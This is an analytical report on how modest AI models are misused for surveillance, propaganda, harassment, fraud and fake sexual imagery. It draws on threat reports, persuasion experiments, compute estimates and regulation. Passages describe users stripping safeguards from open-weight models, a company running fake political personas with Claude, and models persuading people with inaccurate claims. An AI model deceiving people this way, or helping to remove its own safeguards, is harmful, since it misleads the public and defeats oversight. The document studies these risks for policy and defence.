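Most of the surveillance cases in OpenAI's reports are requests to ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a user who wanted project plans and promotional material for a social media "probe", which the user said was for a government client. It would scan six platforms for extremist speech and for political, ethnic and religious content. Another user, probably connected to a government body, wanted a proposal for a "High-Risk Uyghur-Related Inflow Warning Model". The model would compare transport bookings with police records and warn the authorities when people in this category travelled. The proposal didn't define "high-risk". Neither user asked ChatGPT to do the monitoring, and OpenAI could not tell whether anyone had built either system.

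Other requests produced little. One user asked ChatGPT who had organised a petition in Mongolia, and another asked who funded an X account that criticised the Chinese government, but both got only public information that didn't answer their questions. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) reports that a user asked ChatGPT to design a system that would collect "harmful" posts by "key persons", analyse them and send warnings. ChatGPT gave about 500 words of general advice on storing and managing data. OpenAI doesn't say which of its models these users had.

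A ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement claimed that police were already using such technology. The user asked ChatGPT to polish reports on a campaign that used fake accounts to harass dissidents. According to OpenAI, the reports mentioned AI for monitoring and profiling people, and said that teams in one province had tried DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, which are open-weight language models, and YOLOv8, which recognises objects in images. All three date from 2025 or earlier and are well behind today's best models. OpenAI couldn't confirm the user's claim. The reports also described 300 human operators working on online campaigns in that province, so AI had evidently not replaced the staff.

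*The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, contains better evidence of working systems, taken from procurement documents, official announcements and job advertisements. Hangzhou announced in February 2025 that it had added DeepSeek-R1 to its "City Brain", which combines data from across the city. Police in Weiyuan County said their own DeepSeek system could analyse suspects' movements and vehicles. Officials may exaggerate in such announcements, and Ryan and colleagues think city brains are still in the early stages of using generative AI. Image recognition is more established. In 2020 a police newspaper reported that Hangzhou's system had recognised a fugitive in the street and officers had arrested him within 17 minutes.

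AI already does much of the reading in censorship. Chinese platforms use it to scan huge numbers of posts and delete banned material within seconds. Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat, also describes a system that gives users risk scores and can monitor group chats at work. But companies still advertise for human reviewers, usually at $420 to $840 a month, because software is poor at handling satire, coded language and sudden changes in what the Communist Party considers sensitive. One would expect roughly this division of labour with a modestly competent model, which handles most of the material and leaves the difficult cases to people.

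Ryan and colleagues report, though, that DeepSeek and most other commercial models are poor at Uyghur and Tibetan, because few customers need those languages. A state-funded laboratory at Minzu University of China is developing models for both, as well as for Mongolian and Korean, and its stated aim is to monitor public opinion. Until it succeeds, the models' weakness gives a little protection to some of the people the government most wants to watch.

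### A million people and a hundred targets

A system that sorts people will also make mistakes, and these can outnumber its successes even if it seems accurate. For example, a security service might want to find 100 people planning violence in a population of one million. If its software catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else, it will find 90 of the people planning violence and wrongly flag about 10,000 others.

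| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real targets | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Everyone else | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,089 | 989,911 | 1,000,000 |

The software flags 90% of the real targets (its recall), but only 0.9% of the people it flags are real targets (its precision), because innocent people far outnumber targets. A court that convicted everyone flagged would be wrong about 99% of the time. For even half of the flagged people to be real targets, the software could wrongly flag only about one innocent person in 11,000.

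Lermen and colleagues estimate that if only one account in 10,000 had a match, their system would still find about 9% of the matches at 90% precision. But their test was too small to show this. It included only about 5,000 accounts without a match, and the system raised no false alarms on them. A single false alarm would have cut the estimated precision to about 4%. Even with none, the true false-alarm rate could still be one in 2,000, which would mean a precision of about 2%.

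A government willing to punish the innocent can still use a list that is useless as proof. The 10,089 people on it make up 1% of the population but include 90% of the targets. If the government detains them all, it catches 90 people it wanted and frightens many others. The 9,999 mistaken detentions do the government little harm if no court or newspaper can challenge them.

Police in Xinjiang come close to this with the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which Human Rights Watch describes as a program that gathers data about people and flags those it rates as potentially threatening. The authorities send some of those people to "political education" camps. Human Rights Watch (2020) gives the example of "Ms. T", whom officials detained because the system had flagged her for "links to sensitive countries". She had received four calls from a foreign number that belonged to her sister. Ryan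 and colleagues report that early versions of the platform also wrongly classed some people as high-risk because of technical errors, but that police had orders to follow it without question.

The phone searches in Urumqi show that flagging fewer people doesn't necessarily make the flags more accurate. The app found listed files on only about 1,400 of the 1.2 million phones. Human Rights Watch examined the thousand or so different files behind these matches and found that 57% were common religious material, such as readings from the Quran, while 4% called for violence. It couldn't identify another 28%. About 42% of the flagged phones did contain violent or gruesome material, but having such material doesn't mean that someone is planning violence. The main fault lay in the list, which treated ordinary religious practice as a sign of terrorism, so a far better model with the same instructions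 would have flagged the same people.

Human Rights Watch cites an estimate that half a million people were still in prison in September 2022 after the crackdown in Xinjiang. Surveillance technology was central to the crackdown, but the systems described here worked largely by matching files and combining records. This supports the view that a determined state can do enormous harm with modest technology. It also makes it hard to judge how much more harm language models would make possible, since the state did so much without them.

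### What false alarms cost the watcher

False alarms can also burden the people doing the watching. If an officer needs ten hours to check each name on the list, checking all 10,089 would keep about 50 officers busy for a year. If the service has time to check only 1,000, chosen at random, it will find about nine real targets. Officers may also stop taking the alerts seriously after the first few hundred mistakes. A service that actually wants to prevent an attack might do better to follow up tips from the public.

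AI could also do some of the checking. A second check with the same error rates would reduce the list to 81 real targets and about 100 innocent people if its mistakes were unrelated to the first check's. They probably wouldn't be, because two models may well misclassify the same joke as a threat. Still, the reasoning stage in Lermen's system is a second check of this kind, and it raised recall at 99% precision about tenfold.

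False alarms also create much less work if nobody checks them. Ryan and colleagues describe a system for prosecutors in Shanghai that recommends whether to bring a case. A prosecutor who wants to drop a case against the system's advice has to explain why and send an approval form to a senior official, but one who agrees with it has no such paperwork. Under rules like these, correcting a false alarm takes more work than acting on it.

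## Influence operations: persuasion, volume and reach

Police who monitor a government's critics may also want to discredit them or drown them out. A covert influence operation tries to do this, or to change public opinion more widely, while hiding who is behind it. It usually works through fake social media accounts and websites that pose as news outlets. It needs persuasive messages, enough of them to keep the accounts and websites active, and an audience. A weak model might be good enough to meet one of these needs but useless for another.

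### What size adds to a short message

If large models were far more persuasive than small ones, propagandists would need the best models they could get. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024) tested how persuasiveness varies with model size in *Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion*. They had 24 models of very different sizes write 720 short arguments about ten American political issues, such as immigration and healthcare. The researchers recruited 25,982 American adults online. Some read an argument by a model, some read one by a human researcher, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated how much they agreed with the position the arguments supported.

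A message from a model of average size moved opinion by 5.8 percentage points. Larger models did better, but the gain depended on the ratio between two models' sizes. If the smaller model has N₁ parameters and the larger one N₂, then on average:

gain in persuasion = 1.26 × ln(N₂/N₁)

Each tenfold increase in size therefore adds about 2.9 points. Going from 10 billion to 100 billion parameters adds the same amount as going from 1 billion to 10 billion, but takes ten times as many extra parameters.

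Hackenburg and colleagues concluded that the frontier models were "barely more persuasive" than models a tenth of their size. That seems too strong, because 2.9 points is half the average effect. They changed "barely" to "only slightly" in the 2025 journal version, *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*. Comparisons between individual models support their conclusion better. Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, frontier models of early 2024 that are now far behind, were not significantly more persuasive than Qwen1.5-7B, a small open-weight model. The formula predicts a gap of 4.7 points if the two frontier models each had 300 billion parameters, as the researchers assumed, so some small models are evidently much more persuasive than their size would suggest.

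The weakest models failed mostly because they couldn't do the basic task. The researchers scored each message out of three for whether it was coherent, stayed on topic and argued for the assigned side. Models that averaged two or less had no persuasive effect, while the frontier models already had perfect scores. Once the researchers adjusted for this score, model size no longer made a significant difference to persuasiveness. They had not planned this analysis in advance, so it is tentative, but it suggests that the capability threshold for this kind of propaganda is low and that some models with 7 to 13 billion parameters had reached it by 2024. No model was significantly more persuasive than the human researchers.

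### When the model can answer back

A propagandist can also have a model argue with people. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had about 77,000 British adults discuss political issues, 707 in all, with one of 19 models. The models ranged from one with half a billion parameters to GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, which were at the frontier in early 2025 and are now well behind it.

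In Hackenburg's study, conversation was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message when GPT-4o produced both, and 52% more persuasive with GPT-4.5. A month after talking to GPT-4o, people still showed about 40% of the original change. *Testing Theories of Political Persuasion Using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that conversation was little more persuasive than a single generic message. It used GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are also far behind today's models. Hackenburg's study was much larger than earlier ones, so its result probably deserves more weight.

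Each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model made conversations with it 1.6 points more persuasive, about a sixth of the average effect of 9.4 points. The trend was clearest among open-weight models that the researchers had all trained for conversation in the same way. Among models that companies had trained by their own methods, the gain was only 0.3 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

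What developers did after the main training mattered more than computing power. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points. According to the researchers' curve, a hundredfold increase in computing power would add only 3.2 points.

People with small models could make them more persuasive by using a second model to choose among their replies. Hackenburg and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B, the small 2024 model that also appeared in the Chinese monitoring tool, draft at least 12 replies at each turn. A second model then chose the reply most likely to change the person's mind. This raised Llama's persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, which matched the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

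But the second model, which did the choosing, was itself a version of GPT-4o trained on more than 56,000 conversations with people whose opinions the researchers had measured. So the experiment doesn't show that an 8-billion-parameter model can match GPT-4o on its own. A propagandist would need similar data and a model capable of choosing. Such a model is easier to get now that some open-weight models outrank Claude 3.5, a rival of GPT-4o.

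Models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence raised its persuasive effect from 8.3 points to 10.6, but it also made some models less accurate. With that instruction, 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78% without it. The falsehoods don't seem to have helped. When the researchers told the largest Llama model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

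Tailoring the political argument to the person added only 0.4 points. Personal details seemed to matter more in the German phishing trial, perhaps because a phishing email has to look as if it belongs in the recipient's inbox, while a political argument can be much the same for everyone.

### Newer models and campaign advertisements

The newest frontier models in these experiments date from early 2025. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven later models on 19,145 people, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 3, all since surpassed by Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. The issues were the minimum wage and whether illegal immigrants should qualify for cheaper tuition at state colleges.

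Talking to a chatbot raised the share of people who supported an immigration policy by 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 points for a campaign advertisement. On the minimum wage, chatbots persuaded 14% of people and an advertisement about 6%, though the researchers took the advertisement figure from an earlier study and adjusted it to fit their sample. An earlier experiment with Claude 3.5 had found no clear difference between AI and advertisements. Chen and colleagues therefore conclude that recent gains in general ability have made models substantially more persuasive.

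They may be right, but they didn't measure how persuasion changes with size or computing power, so their results can't replace the earlier curve. More capable models also weren't always more persuasive. Grok 4 had scored roughly twice as high as OpenAI's o3 on a difficult general exam, yet it was the least persuasive of four models in the second experiment. The gap between the best and worst models was 7 points. Instructions made a bigger difference for GPT-5, which moved 20% of people when the researchers simply told it to persuade them, but only 11% when they told it to rely on information. For the other three models, the same change made a difference of only two or three points, and not always in the same direction.

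The comparison with advertisements also favours the chatbots, because an advertisement lasted 30 to 60 seconds, while a typical conversation ran to seven turns and more than 600 words from the chatbot. A human campaigner might have done just as well with that much of someone's attention. These percentages can't be compared with Hackenburg's, because Chen and colleagues counted people who changed sides, while Hackenburg measured the average movement along a scale.

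### More articles, and different ones

Before language models, publishing at high volume took a lot of staff. According to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, Russia's operation around the 2016 American election employed 400 people and published almost 1,000 items a week at its height.

In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) measured what changed when a real operation adopted AI. The website DC Weekly posed as an American news outlet but belonged to a Russian influence operation. Until September 2023 it copied articles from other sites, mainly the far-right Gateway Pundit and the Russian state broadcaster RT, and replaced those sites' names with its own. On 20 September it began using a language model to rewrite articles. Text that the site published by mistake identified the model as GPT-3,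 which was already behind GPT-4 at the time and is now very far behind current models.

The site then published 2.4 times as many articles a day as it had in its busier months before the change. Wack and colleagues also showed 880 Americans a selection of its articles about Ukraine, ten from before the change and ten from after. The AI articles were slightly less persuasive, but the difference was not significant, and readers found the website equally credible.

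Copying and pasting was already quick, so AI may have increased the site's output so much by giving it a wider choice of material. Before, the site needed articles that already had the right slant, and only a few outlets published those. With AI, it could take a story from Fox News or a Russian-language source and have the model translate it or add the slant. The range of topics widened, and AI also scored possible stories for importance. Since the change happened at one website, Wack and colleagues can't rule out that something else changed at the same time, such as staff size.

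The operators seem to have checked very little of this. Some articles went out with the model's notes still attached, including a note that the tone was "critical of the US position backing the war in Ukraine". Most articles were there only to make the site look genuine, so a few bad ones hardly mattered. Among them the operators planted more than a dozen carefully invented stories, mostly about corruption in Ukraine. One claimed that President Zelensky had bought luxury yachts, and tens of thousands of people, including members of Congress, repeated it on social media. The operation's success depended on a handful of stories, so a weak model could supply the rest.

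### One prompt, six audiences

A Russian operation that OpenAI calls "Fish Food" comes close to an experiment on reach. According to OpenAI's February 2026 report, one of its members got seven short posts from ChatGPT with a single request, and six of them appeared on X under different accounts. The most viewed post got over 150,000 views from an account with more than 600,000 followers, while the least viewed got 57 from an account with 827.

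The same model wrote all six posts at the same moment, so its ability can't explain why one got about 2,600 times as many views as another. A better model might have made each post a little more persuasive, but that would have mattered very little compared with the difference in followers.

OpenAI rates the reach of such operations on a scale that Ben Nimmo proposed in 2020 in Brookings' *The Breakout Scale*. Breakout is the spread of propaganda beyond the accounts that planted it to real audiences. The scale has six categories:

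| Category | How far the operation has spread |
|---|---|
| 1 | One community on one platform |
| 2 | One community on several platforms, or several communities on one platform |
| 3 | Several communities on several platforms |
| 4 | Mainstream media |
| 5 | Celebrities, political candidates or other prominent people |
| 6 | A policy response or other concrete action, or a call for violence |

Researchers can apply the scale as soon as they find an operation, because it relies on observable evidence rather than people's beliefs. Fish Food reached the top of Category 3. The yacht story would belong in Category 5 by Nimmo's definitions, because members of Congress repeated it.

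The two campaigns in OpenAI's June 2026 report got no further than Category 1. Both probably came from China. In one, people posing as Americans complained on X that data centres were raising electricity bills. In the other, fake accounts criticised American tariffs and technology policy, and some related accounts falsely claimed that criminals had obtained ChatGPT users' data. Most of the posts got little or no response. OpenAI doesn't name the models the operators used, but they were older than GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI is not a neutral judge of either campaign, because it depends on data centres and was a target of the second campaign.

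Two other operations in the February report spread further because real news outlets published their work. One placed articles in African media under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, a supposed scholar with a Norwegian doctorate. OpenAI found 53 articles under his name but no credible evidence that he exists. A Ghanaian website published one of them even though the text was garbled. Somebody had deleted its dashes, apparently to hide that AI had written it. The operation had little success on social media, but OpenAI put it at the low end of Category 4 because of these articles. They only had to be good enough for an editor to accept, since the outlets already had readers.

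### A campaign that ChatGPT refused to plan

The harassment campaign described by the ChatGPT user with links to Chinese law enforcement had far more resources. The user called this work "cyber special operations". In October 2025 the user asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, a Japanese politician who soon became prime minister. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later the user asked it to polish a progress report on the campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help.

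The user's reports suggest that the teams mainly ran open-weight models on their own computers, where no company could refuse their requests. None of the Takaichi posts that OpenAI found seemed to come from its models, though one account had labelled some of its cartoons as AI-generated.

Hardly anyone saw the campaign. By late November its YouTube videos had at most four views each, and most of its posts on X had no response. The user admitted that the platforms had removed almost 200 of its accounts within days. Another report described an effort that employed hundreds of people and made more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms. Fewer than 150 of those posts, or less than 0.3%, got over 300 shares or comments.

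### Was falsehood ever in short supply?

Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argue in *Misinformation Reloaded?* that demand limits how much misinformation people consume. False stories were already free and plentiful, yet the average internet user saw very few of them, and a small group of strong partisans and people with little trust in institutions read most of them. AI can't give people more time to read. It may make lies more convincing, but it can help reliable news outlets too. Simon and colleagues calculate that, because people see so much more reliable news, AI would have to increase the appeal of misleading content 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable content for misinformation to benefit more overall.

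Their evidence comes mostly from rich democracies with competitive media, and they accept that AI might do more damage elsewhere. The evidence also concerns material that people come across and read. They mention that chatbots might befriend people online and then feed them misinformation, but set this aside as "entirely speculative".

The idea that AI could influence people by building relationships with them is less speculative now. In Gressel's trial, volunteers trusted an AI more than a human stranger after a week of texting. Anthropic reported in April 2025 that a company had used Claude to run fake political personas for paying clients. Anthropic expected such operations to become common, and argued that researchers needed ways to assess propaganda that works by building relationships. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* (2026) takes up this suggestion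 with a framework that also covers private conversations with AI and how fake personas become part of a community.

Others worry about large groups of AI personas that work together. An article listed by Phys.org in February 2026 warned that such swarms could sway people's beliefs and threaten democracy. Its author had searched for AI-written bot accounts on Twitter in mid-2023, shortly before the platform ended academics' free access to its data. Such accounts are now harder to find, so the small number of known cases is weak evidence that they are rare.

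The conversation experiments show that AI can change the opinions of people who talk to it, but they don't show how many people would choose to talk to it. Hackenburg's participants could have stopped after two turns without losing their fee, but on average they continued for seven. That suggests some willingness to talk, though unlike strangers on the internet, they had signed up for a study.

The effect on national opinion depends heavily on how many people take part. If an operation persuaded one adult in 1,000 to have such a conversation, and each conversation moved that person's opinion by nine points, the national average would move by less than a hundredth of a point. A model trained with ten times the computing power would barely change this, but getting ten times as many people to talk would multiply the effect by ten. The operation could still matter if it concentrated on a few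 thousand voters in a close contest.

Simon and colleagues therefore seem to be right about mass posting, at least in the countries they studied. Their critics have identified a different method, but nobody has yet measured its effect on public opinion outside an experiment.

### Audiences of one

Views and shares are a poor measure of harassment, because the message only has to reach its target. The Chinese teams claimed to have used a fake obituary and photographs of a gravestone to announce the death of Jie Lijian, a dissident who was alive. Such posts did spread in August 2023. The teams also described using more than 50 fake accounts against one pro-Taiwan user and sending that user terrorist images. An attack like this might never rise above Category 1 on the Breakout Scale.

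According to the user's reports, some dissidents had lost followers, posted less or given up entirely. OpenAI couldn't verify most of this, but it found that X had restricted the account of Hui Bo, a critic. The teams said they had provoked him into arguments and then reported him thousands of times. Three of the accounts they had attacked, including his, were still active at the end of November 2025.

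It is unclear how much AI added to these attacks. The reports mention AI-made screenshots as false evidence against dissidents, but the obituary campaign dates from 2023, and putting up posters near the homes of a critic's relatives requires no AI. Still, even a very weak model can write insults in 50 different voices.

Slow effects are also easy to miss. The people behind the data centre campaign planned to build believable Facebook accounts over a long period, starting with posts about daily life and current affairs. Such accounts would look like failures at first, even if they later found an audience. Hackenburg's follow-up came one month after a single conversation, so it can't show what a year of contact with a friendly account would do.

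## How little computing power is needed

The Chinese teams that harassed dissidents seem to have run open-weight models on their own computers. Whether an ordinary criminal could do the same depends partly on how much computing power such a campaign takes. Puri, a researcher at the RAND think tank, estimated that it takes very little with small models (fewer than 30 billion parameters).

### A tenth of the size in a year

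Puri first measured how fast small models were catching up with larger ones, using a leaderboard from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. It covered more than 5,000 open-weight language models and gave each an average score on six tests of skills such as mathematics, reasoning and following instructions. The best model scored only 52%. For each date, Puri took the models that had beaten a given score and found the size below which the smallest quarter of them fell. For a score of 35%, that size shrank about tenfold in a year, equivalent to a drop from 70 billion parameters to 7 billion.

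The tenfold figure is rough. The size that Puri measured would fall if people uploaded more small models, even if the smallest good one hadn't shrunk. Puri also acknowledges that developers may tune their models to well-known tests, and none of the six tests measures deception. But the same trend appears within Meta's Llama family, where uploads by other people can't explain it. Llama models improved at every size, and the small and large ones ended up fairly close together, at around 45%.

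### Four campaigns on old chips

Puri then worked out what it would take for small models to produce as much material as four kinds of past abuse did.

| Past case | What the models would have to produce |
|---|---|
| About 13,000 bot accounts that posted 65,000 tweets about Brexit | 50,000 to 100,000 posts in 15 to 30 days |
| Emails impersonating staff at Ubiquiti, a technology company that lost over $46 million in 2015 | 2,500 to 25,000 emails in 15 to 30 days |
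| Phone fraud with cloned voices | Spoken replies in a live call, each within a second or two |
| DeepNude, a 2019 program that made fake nude images of real people | About 100,000 images in one to three months |

To estimate the computing needs, Puri ran small models on a V100, a data-centre chip from 2017, and recorded how many operations and how much memory traffic each piece of text, sound or imagery required. The language models were Phi-2 and Mistral 7B, both from 2023 and very far behind the best models of December 2026. Puri then simulated each campaign many times with different message lengths, durations and model sizes. The upper estimates include an extra factor of ten for work the simulation left out, such as researching the victims.

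One V100 could meet much of the estimated range of computing needs for every campaign, and so could one M2 Ultra, a chip in some Apple desktop computers. Ten V100s would exceed all the upper estimates, and Puri found that they would cost only thousands of dollars second-hand. In the break-even formula, this price is a small fixed cost F, after which each message costs little more than electricity.

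A rough calculation for the Brexit case shows why so little computing power is needed. Even 100,000 posts of 100 tokens each, spread over 15 days, require generating fewer than eight tokens a second, or about six words, which is little more than twice the speed of ordinary speech. The phone fraud produces far less text, but it needs faster hardware relative to the amount of text because the victim is waiting for an answer.

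### What the estimate leaves out

Puri's estimate shows that small models could produce enough material for these campaigns, but not that the campaigns would succeed. Puri concedes that it is "not totally proven" that models of this size are good enough, but expects they soon will be if they aren't already.

The gap matters most in the Ubiquiti case. Puri assumes that the attacker already controls the company email accounts he needs, which may be the hardest part of the fraud. After that, writing 10,000 emails is easy, but the attacker still has to persuade somebody to transfer millions of dollars. The Brexit comparison has a similar problem, because the number of posts is a poor guide to their effect. One of the Chinese efforts described in the last section made more than 50,000 posts, and hardly any of them attracted an audience.

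Other experiments fill part of this gap. In the German phishing trial, models with 3 to 14 billion parameters got about 10% of recipients to click, and some models of a similar size wrote political messages about as persuasive as those of much larger ones. Puri also cites experiments in which people recognised synthetic faces and voices only about 60% of the time, although the models that produced them were tiny even for small models. But it is easier to deceive someone with a recording than in a conversation where they can ask questions, and Puri cites no trial of a small model holding a live phone call. So the evidence that small models are good enough is fairly strong for short written messages and much weaker for frauds that depend on a long or live exchange.

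### Thresholds that miss these models

Some laws use computing power as a sign that an AI model may be dangerous. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on general-purpose AI explains that the EU's AI Act presumes that a model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft.

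A model can be very useful to criminals and still fall well below this threshold. Llama 3.1 8B, which gave the most help in the UK's fraud tests once its safeguards were removed, was trained on about 15 trillion tokens of text. At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, its training took about 7 × 10²³ operations, a fourteenth of the threshold. The Act therefore doesn't require its developer to test whether the model helps fraudsters, though it does impose some other duties, such as publishing a summary of the training data.

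The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, but only if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. According to the Commission, somebody who modifies a model takes on the Act's duties for developers only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power of the original training. Retraining an open-weight model to remove its safeguards takes far less, so those duties would not normally apply to somebody who does this.

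Lowering the threshold to include Llama 3.1 8B would also cover a huge number of harmless models. The Commission treats 10²³ operations as the sign of a general-purpose model, and says this is typical of a model with a billion parameters. A systemic-risk threshold close to that would impose the rules for the most advanced models on almost everybody who builds a language model.

Limits on the computing power used to run models, for instance through export controls on chips, have the same problem. Puri compared the four campaigns with five ordinary uses of AI and reports that all five ordinary uses needed more computing power. The table adds a rough figure for the Brexit-style campaign, based on Puri's assumptions and two operations per parameter for each token.

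| Task | Operations |
|---|---|
| Transcribing one day's calls at a 20-person call centre | 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ |
| Checking one day's email for phishing at a firm of 1,000 people | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ |
| Brexit-style campaign | 10¹⁶ to 6 × 10¹⁷ |
| Recognising objects during four hours of autonomous driving | 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷ |
| Predicting the structures of 559 proteins | 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ |
| Training a system that recommends products or advertisements | 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ |

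The two smallest tasks don't fit Puri's claim. But they cover only one day, and the email figure seems to be wrong. If 1,000 employees each receive 100 emails of 100 tokens, the total is 10 million tokens, not the 800,000 that Puri gives. With the corrected figure, a day of checking email takes about as much computing as the smallest version of the campaign. The claim is still too strong, but the ranges overlap so much that no limit on computing could stop the campaign without also stopping a biology laboratory.

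Puri accepts that such limits could still restrain misuse that depends on scale, such as mass surveillance. But a government that wants to watch its population may have its own data centres.

Political pressure in Europe has been to raise the training threshold. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted a higher one to reduce the burden on local companies. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that by April 2026 the Commission had not committed to a change, although tens of models were about to pass 10²⁵. A higher threshold may well make sense for finding frontier models, but it would leave small models even further outside the rules.

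### What open weights change

Low computing needs matter more when the model is open-weight, because the person running it doesn't need an account, and the developer can't monitor or withdraw copies, or stop users from removing the safeguards. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) that the developer also can't fix a safeguard that turns out to be weak.

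Openness also has benefits. A hospital could run such a model without sending patients' records to an AI company, and nobody else could change or withdraw the model it relied on. Some safety research also requires access to the weights.

AISI compared open and closed models on hacking tasks. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, did about as well on short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model released four months earlier. On long simulated attacks, it matched Claude Opus 4.5, released less than seven months earlier. All three are behind the strongest models of December 2026. In 2025, open models were six to ten months behind closed ones. These results suggest that safeguards on closed models give defenders only a few months before open models catch up, though AISI warns against applying the results to abilities other than hacking.

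The open-weight models were also cheaper. On tasks that both models always solved, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task at advertised prices and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost 28 cents. For an attacker who makes thousands of attempts, that difference could matter more than a few months' lead in ability.

Small open-weight models can run without expensive or rented machines, but the strongest ones still need them. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has nearly 3 trillion parameters, about 100 times Puri's limit for a small model. Even at one byte per parameter, it would need about 3 terabytes of memory, far more than any home computer has.

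### Taking the dangerous material out

If users can remove safeguards, a developer might instead try to keep a dangerous skill out of the model in the first place. Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, an improved version of K3, by removing material about cyberattacks from its training. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results of the company's own test, in which models had to exploit real software flaws:

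| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the released model still solved more than twice as many tasks as K3, which was already good at hacking. CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI, had found that K3 outperformed GLM-5.2. Without the cuts, the new training would have added 57 points to K3's score, and the cuts prevented only about a sixth of that gain.

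One reason may be that exploiting a flaw draws on general programming skill, which Moonshot was trying to improve. The company reports that K3.1 Pro beat GPT-6 Astra on a test of coding agents and came within a point of Claude Opus 5.5, although it says the model remains behind the best closed models at hacking. The cuts may also have come too late. Moonshot says on its Kimi blog that it made K3.1 Pro by training K3 further, so the new model probably kept whatever K3 already knew about hacking. A developer who left the material out from the start might do better.

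The cuts also did little to limit what attackers could get, because DeepSeek's model scored higher than the released K3.1 Pro and was open-weight too. One company's restraint protects the public only if its competitors show the same restraint or have weaker models.

This approach looks even less promising against fraud. A developer can at least recognise a guide to breaking into computers and delete it from the training data. But a romance scammer needs a model that can write affectionate messages in good Indonesian, a skill it would have learned from ordinary letters, novels and conversations. A model trained without these would also be useless to nearly everyone else.

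### Fake sexual images

Fake sexual images of real people are the clearest case of serious harm from small models, as Kapoor and colleagues concluded in 2024. DeepNude, which made such images with a small image model, appeared in 2019, before any of the chatbots discussed here. According to Puri, people downloaded it more than 95,000 times in its first week. When the original download page closed, copies appeared on other sites, and some still circulate.

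Puri connects DeepNude with the later rise in sextortion, in which criminals threaten to publish sexual images unless the victim pays. But many sextortionists use real pictures that they tricked the victim into sending, so it isn't clear how much of the rise is due to AI.

The figures for images of children are better. The Internet Watch Foundation is a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material online and works to have it removed. Its *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) reports that the charity's analysts identified 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, 14% more than the year before. YJLC's *AI Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2026) adds that 3,443 of these were videos, an increase of 26,385%, which implies only about 13 videos in 2024. The number of still images must therefore have fallen by about a third, from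 roughly 7,000 to 4,586.

The growth in 2025 came entirely from video, which is harder for a model to produce. Small, old models were enough to start this kind of abuse, but better ones seem to have extended it. The totals depend on where the analysts looked, and they don't show which models the offenders used.

Children are reporting more fake sexual images of themselves. CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* gives figures from a service that children can use to ask for sexual images of themselves to be taken down. In the first half of 2026, the service received 420 reports of images that the children believed were faked, compared with 397 in all of 2025. Some of these fakes may have been made with ordinary editing software, which doesn't require an advanced model.

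The EU has dealt with this abuse without a computing threshold. The AI Act has prohibited AI-generated sexual images of people who haven't consented, and AI-generated child sexual abuse material, since 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). The law firm Paul Weiss notes that the ban also covers general systems that foreseeably produce such images if the provider hasn't taken adequate precautions. Companies that break the ban risk a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026).

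A rule like this can apply to a model of any size because the forbidden output is easy to define. A rule against scam messages would be much harder to write because they often look like honest ones.

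## Where modest competence has not been enough

If cheap AI models are as useful for crime as the evidence so far suggests, criminals should have noticed by now. Hughes and colleagues looked for signs of this in underground forums and chat channels. They collected 97,895 threads that mentioned AI or related terms, from November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, to 10 December 2025. They read about 3,200 of these closely, and one researcher went through another 20,000 discussions.

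Besides running social media bots and romance scams, people on the forums used AI mainly to fill websites with text to earn advertising money. Those who could already program used chatbots much as they had used search engines, to explain errors and write routine code. Beginners were better off with the ready-made attack scripts already circulating. Hughes and colleagues found no credible account of anyone using a language model to discover a new software flaw.

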